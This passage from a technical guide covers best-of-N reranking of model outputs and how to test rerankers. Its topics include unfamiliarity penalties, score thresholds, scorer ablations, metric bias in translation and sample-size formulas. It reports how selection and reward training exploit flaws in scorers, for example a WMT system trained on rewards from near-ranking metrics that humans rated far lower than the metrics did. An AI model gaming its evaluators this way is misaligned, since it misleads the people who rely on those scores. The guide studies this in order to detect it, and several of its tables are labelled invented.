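The previous rules limit selection regardless of why a candidate scored well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of candidates unlike the generator's usual output, assuming the scorer is least reliable on them.

Their method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a text. The training texts are the generator's own answers, without labels for right and wrong. The predictor should then be accurate on typical answers and inaccurate on unusual ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

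r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward, h is the reward model's internal representation, P is the prediction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The candidate with the highest adjusted score wins.

The team used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to generate up to 512 answers per question, and scored them with a small reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers, but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, the number of answers per question, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

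| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best, so the reward model did more harm than good there. Capping N would also have avoided much of the damage, since the reward model's accuracy on BigBench-Hard was 15.6 points higher at the best N than at an N of 512.

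Part of the gain came from formatting. The prompts required the generator to put its final number after a special marker, and the penalty lowered the scores of answers that didn't. The reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that omitted the marker. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems, most responses contained the right answer but not all followed the required format. A simple program that checked for the marker might therefore achieve some of the same improvement.

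On GSM8K, the strength of the penalty mattered less once it was fairly high. Strength is measured on a scale from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% at a strength of 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy reached only 74.9%. Predictors that reproduced the representation most closely gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

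The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward model itself. It also requires access to that model's internals, so it can't be used with many commercial judges. On GSM8K it was more stable than soft best-of-N and the regularised rule, and combining it with either made little difference.

This method is riskier for fiction. The team proved an advantage over best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting, where the features that mislead the scorer contribute nothing to true quality. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic, but an unfamiliar feature may be the best thing about a story. A predictor trained on a generator's usual stories would favour the plots the generator already overuses. Penalising disagreement among several scorers, as some ensembles do, is also pessimistic but doesn't directly penalise novelty.

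### Returning nothing

The last remedy sets a minimum score for every property. If no candidate meets every minimum, the system returns nothing or asks a person. This is the only remedy that can handle a batch with no good candidates. It assumes that a score means the same thing from one prompt to the next, so it needs calibrated scorers. It also leaves some requests unanswered or takes up someone's time.

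This safeguard weakens as the number of candidates grows. Suppose every candidate for a difficult prompt is bad, and the scorers pass 1% of bad candidates. The chance that at least one passes is 10% with ten candidates and 47% with 64. To keep it at 5% with 64 candidates, the scorers would have to pass no more than about 0.08% of bad ones.

Khattar and colleagues observed this effect with their robots. Their rule discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the remaining action with the best progress score, or did nothing if none remained. With noisy object positions, the rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

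### The remedies on one case

The next table applies each remedy to the invented case. The soft rule uses percentiles, and the soft and regularised rules both use their best settings. The unfamiliarity penalty is assumed to catch 90% of keyword stories and not affect ordinary ones.

| Rule | Candidates | Keyword stories among those returned | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, no limit | 256 | 92% | 0.8 |
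| Top score, capped | 10 | 10% | 8.2 |
| Soft choice | 256 | 10% | 8.1 |
| Random choice from the top 26 | 256 | 10% | 8.6 |
| Regularised selection | 256 | 8% | 8.3 |
| Unfamiliarity penalty | 256 | 23% | 7.7 |
| Unfamiliarity penalty, capped | 30 | 3% | 9.4 |
| Nothing returned below a score of 9 | 10 | 14% | 8.2 |

The cap, the soft choice, the random choice and regularised selection give similar results because none of them distinguishes keyword stories from good ones. They only limit how much selection can increase the share of keyword stories. A designer who can measure quality should therefore start with the cap, which needs the fewest candidates.

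The penalty works best because it identifies the faulty stories, but adding a cap still helps, since the penalty misses some keyword stories. The minimum score leaves 32% of prompts unanswered without raising the average quality of the stories returned. It removes mediocre ordinary stories but no keyword stories, so keyword stories make up a larger share of what remains.

If keyword stories looked familiar to the predictor, the penalty would not affect them, and the best of 30 would average 7.2 instead of 9.4. None of these remedies can detect a familiar-looking candidate that every scorer overrates. For example, a fluent story with an otherwise typical plot might have the ferryman mention the debt before anyone has told him about it. If the scorers all miss the mistake, the story passes every threshold and incurs no penalty for unfamiliarity or disagreement. A cap of ten keeps the mistake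 to at most 10% of the selected stories if 1% of the generator's stories contain it, but guarantees no limit if 30% do.

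## Testing a reranker

Most of the limits just described depend on a setting, such as the number of candidates or a temperature, and a designer has to measure output quality to choose it well. The scorers' own scores can't serve as that measure, because the average winning score rises with the number of candidates even if the scores are random. A test needs a judge from outside the system and other selection rules to compare the reranker with.

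### Comparisons to run first

The tester draws one batch of candidates per prompt and applies every selection rule to the same batch, so that a lucky batch helps all the rules equally. Suppose readers say whether they would accept each of 16 stories per prompt, with these invented results:

| Selection rule | Chosen stories that readers accept |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 30% |
| Generator's ordinary first output | 34% |
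| Best single scorer | 42% |
| All three scorers | 45% |
| Best candidate available | 70% |

The comparison with a random candidate comes first, because it shows whether the scores contain useful information. Comparing with the generator's first output then shows whether reranking improves on what users would get without it. These two baselines are equal on average if all candidates are drawn independently with the same settings. But a system may raise the temperature to make its candidates more varied, which can lower their average quality. In the table, 4 of the 15 points gained over a random choice only make up for that loss.

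Some systems need a different baseline. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each text eight times, asking it each time to improve its previous version, so the natural baseline is the last version rather than the first.

The tester should pick the best single scorer on prompts outside the test set, because otherwise it may look best by luck. In the table, one scorer alone achieves 42%. Adding the other two gains 3 points, which must be enough to justify running them.

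A reranker can do no better than choosing the best candidate in each batch. The reranker gains 15 of the 40 points between a random choice and this ceiling, or 38%. Careless readers can make the ceiling look too high. If a reader wrongly accepts one bad story in ten, a batch of 16 bad stories will appear to contain at least one good one 81% of the time. A second reader should therefore confirm the best candidate in each batch.

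### Removing one scorer at a time

The next step is to remove each scorer in turn, refit the weights of the others and select again from the same batches. Without refitting, the result may show only that the old weights no longer suit the remaining scorers.

Suppose acceptance falls from 45% to 36% without the character scorer but stays at 45% without the relevance scorer. Perhaps the relevance scorer makes no difference because nearly every candidate is already relevant, or because the event-order scorer also penalises irrelevant events. Removing both the relevance and event-order scorers helps to distinguish these explanations. If acceptance falls much further than it does without the event-order scorer alone, the two scorers overlap, and each was compensating when the other was removed.

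Testing each scorer alone does not show whether it helps when combined with the others. In the plot-rescoring system, the scorer for order within sentences ranked plots poorly by itself but improved the full set of scorers.

Removing a scorer often leaves the winning candidate unchanged, so readers need to compare outputs only for the prompts where the winner changes. If it changes on 30% of prompts, the average effect across all prompts is 30% of the effect on the pairs they read.

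### Why overall agreement can mislead

Developers often validate a scorer by its correlation with human ratings over a large collection of answers to different prompts. A scorer can do well on this test by recognising easy prompts, but that doesn't help a reranker choose between answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, readers and two scorers rate three answers, A, B and C, to each of three prompts.

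| Prompt | Readers' ratings of A, B, C | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Across all nine answers, Scorer 1's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the readers' ratings, and Scorer 2's have a correlation of 0.32. Yet Scorer 1 picks the worst answer every time, so its picks have an average rating of 4, while Scorer 2 picks the best answer every time, and its picks average 6. A random choice would average 5.

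Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder form of this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B (one of them with different instructions) and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with stored quality labels, treating the labels as correct.

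GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. About four-fifths of the variation in the labels was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Its recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that it achieved, was 21.0%.

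Other tests in the same paper show how much the choice of candidates matters:

| Test | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| Main test plus a deliberately bad answer | 0.82 | Not given | 67.2% |
| 512 mathematics problems | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 24 prompts, all answers from one generator | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

Adding one obviously bad answer per prompt made the same judge look far better, although it was no better at separating close candidates. The last row is closest to ordinary best-of-N but has too few prompts to give a reliable figure.

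Calibration doesn't fix the problem. When Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores without changing their order, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

Asking judges to compare answers directly may help. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with comparisons, though 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But when judges compared all four answers to a prompt with each other, recovery was lower than with separate scores. It fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was almost four times as high on those 40 prompts as on the 7,000 pairs, so a published recovery figure may not apply to a new system.

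### Why the selecting scorer must not also grade

A reranker selects the outputs that its scorer rates highest, so their scores on that scorer will rise whether or not the outputs are better. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, because researchers there have both automatic metrics and professional raters.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. For metrics that need a reference translation, they scored each candidate using the other candidates as references and kept the one with the best average score. The baseline, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. In the table, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are trained neural networks, and chrF counts matching runs of characters. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the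 other metrics.

| Selection by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |

Scores on each neural metric rose most when that metric selected the translations, but they also rose when the other metric did. A tester who selected with one and graded with the other would have concluded that reranking worked. Professional raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They found that selecting by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases the selected translations were significantly worse.

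The selected translations tended to be less accurate, even where they were more fluent. In one Chinese passage, a seller says an item has not shipped and can go out in the afternoon. Reranking with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation saying it was out of stock. Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, which newer generators already have. An ensemble that chose the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics did beat greedy decoding in human evaluation.

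The annual evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) show the same bias. In 2024 the system Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human raters put it in the winning group for only eight. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the metric COMET, which the system used to select translations and the organisers used to rank systems.

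The next year, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favour systems that rerank. However, the most striking gap between automatic and human scores that year came from training. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also judged. Its developers had trained it on rewards from metrics closely related to those used in the ranking. For English to Icelandic, human raters gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for a human translator.

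Language-model judges have the same weakness. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose among 20 translations from Chinese to English. Prometheus 2's average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

When COMET selected translations into Chinese, COMET and chrF still agreed for about 63% of texts on whether the translation had improved. The conflict came from about a third of texts, where the COMET score rose and the chrF score fell. A human reader should check those texts first.

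### Choosing an outside judge

**Human readers** provide the most direct evidence about stories, but only if they actually read the text. In the 2018 story experiment, hurried crowd workers preferred machine text to the novelists' own. At WMT in 2025, raters of English–Ukrainian translations spent about 0.3 seconds per English word, roughly enough time to read the English once without the translation. Yet their scores correlated at 0.64. Raters of English–Japanese translations took over three times as long per word and their scores correlated at only 0.28, so agreement between readers doesn't prove that they were careful.

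Readers can also agree because they are judging the same superficial feature. In the Serbian evaluation, some raters marked every word as an error when a translation used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but elsewhere failed to mark words that don't exist. To check readers' judgments, a tester can ask a factual question about each story, repeat some pairs in the opposite order, and include a few stories with a planted contradiction.

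**A language model from another family** costs less and can judge every prompt. Wu, Troshin and colleagues tested judges and metrics against human ratings from WMT 2025, asking each to pick the best of eight translations for about 200 paragraphs per language. The metrics picked the top-rated translation 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The judges picked it 14% to 22% of the time in Chinese and 28% to 37% in Russian. Noisy ratings probably lowered the results for both metrics and judges, particularly in Chinese, where the correlation between human raters was only 0.23.

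In the order-swapping test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on Chinese translations about half the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so about 13% of the time. A judge can pass this test and still make the same mistakes as the scorers. On graded criteria, the two kinds of judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* agreed more with each other than with human labels.

**An exact check**, such as a hidden software test, isn't affected by fluency or style. For stories, a program could check that a character described as dead in the prompt never speaks, provided it can reliably identify speakers. Such checks cover only narrow properties, and those that rely on a reference answer inherit its errors. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that swapping names in the reference translations for nine systems changed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems when scored with chrF.

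Two independent checks are much better than one. If each has a 10% chance of approving a reranker that doesn't work, both will approve it 1% of the time, or 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When the checks disagree, the tester knows to read the outputs, whereas a single check gives no sign that it has failed. As with scorers, the best pairs use different evidence, such as human judgments and a program's results.

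### Warning signs as N grows

Some side effects of selection are easy to count, so a tester can track them on every output at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

| Sign | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Median number of words |
| Copying | Share of five-word phrases that also appear in the prompt or source |
| List formats | Share of outputs with bullets, numbering or headings |
| Lost detail | Named characters per story, or figures per summary |
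| Less variety | Share of winners with the same kind of ending or central idea |
| Widening gap | Winning score compared with the outside judge's rating |

Several of these changes appeared in the experiments described earlier. They aren't always faults, since a longer story may be better. Readers can check by comparing selected stories with unselected ones of similar length. If the selected stories no longer seem better, the scorer was probably choosing mainly by length.

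The padding test for length bias also works for other suspected faults. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues mixed untranslated source text into reference translations and scored the results with the metric CometKiwi-XL. The average scores were 0.55 for complete reference translations, 0.46 for versions with roughly the first quarter left untranslated, and 0.23 for the source text alone, so the metric penalised copying, at least on average.

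Testers have to measure a reranker's effect on variety by comparing winners from different batches, because selection doesn't change the candidates in a batch. They can draw several batches for one prompt and check whether the winners share a plot more often than randomly chosen candidates do.

The warning sign is an outside rating that levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. A widening gap between the two is not enough, because harmless random errors also produce one. Small falls are hard to detect. Distinguishing a 60% win rate over unselected stories at N = 16 from 56% at N = 64 takes about 2,400 comparisons at each setting, so a problem may appear first in the counts that are quick to collect.

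### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose readers compare the reranker's choice with a baseline story and the reranker's true win rate is p. The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of comparisons needed is then about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

With p = 0.55, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, which gives about 780 comparisons.

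| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 100 comparisons, a test would detect a 55% win rate about 17% of the time. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a reranker doesn't help.

These figures exclude ties, so if readers call a fifth of the pairs equal, the tester needs about 980 pairs to get 780 verdicts. The figures also assume one verdict per prompt. If the correlation between readers is 0.4, three readers of the same pair are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for correlated scorers. The same precision then requires about 470 prompts and 1,410 readings, instead of 780 of each. Adding prompts is therefore usually a better use of readers' time than adding readers per prompt.

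The analysis should also treat the prompt as the unit. Landesberg estimated margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random, with all their answers, and recalculating the result each time. Treating answers to the same prompt as unrelated could make the margins too small.

Reading two 500-word stories takes about four minutes, so 780 comparisons take roughly 52 hours. A tester can save much of that time by using a model judge to discard weak designs, then having people compare only the final design's picks with the generator's first outputs and the best single scorer's picks.
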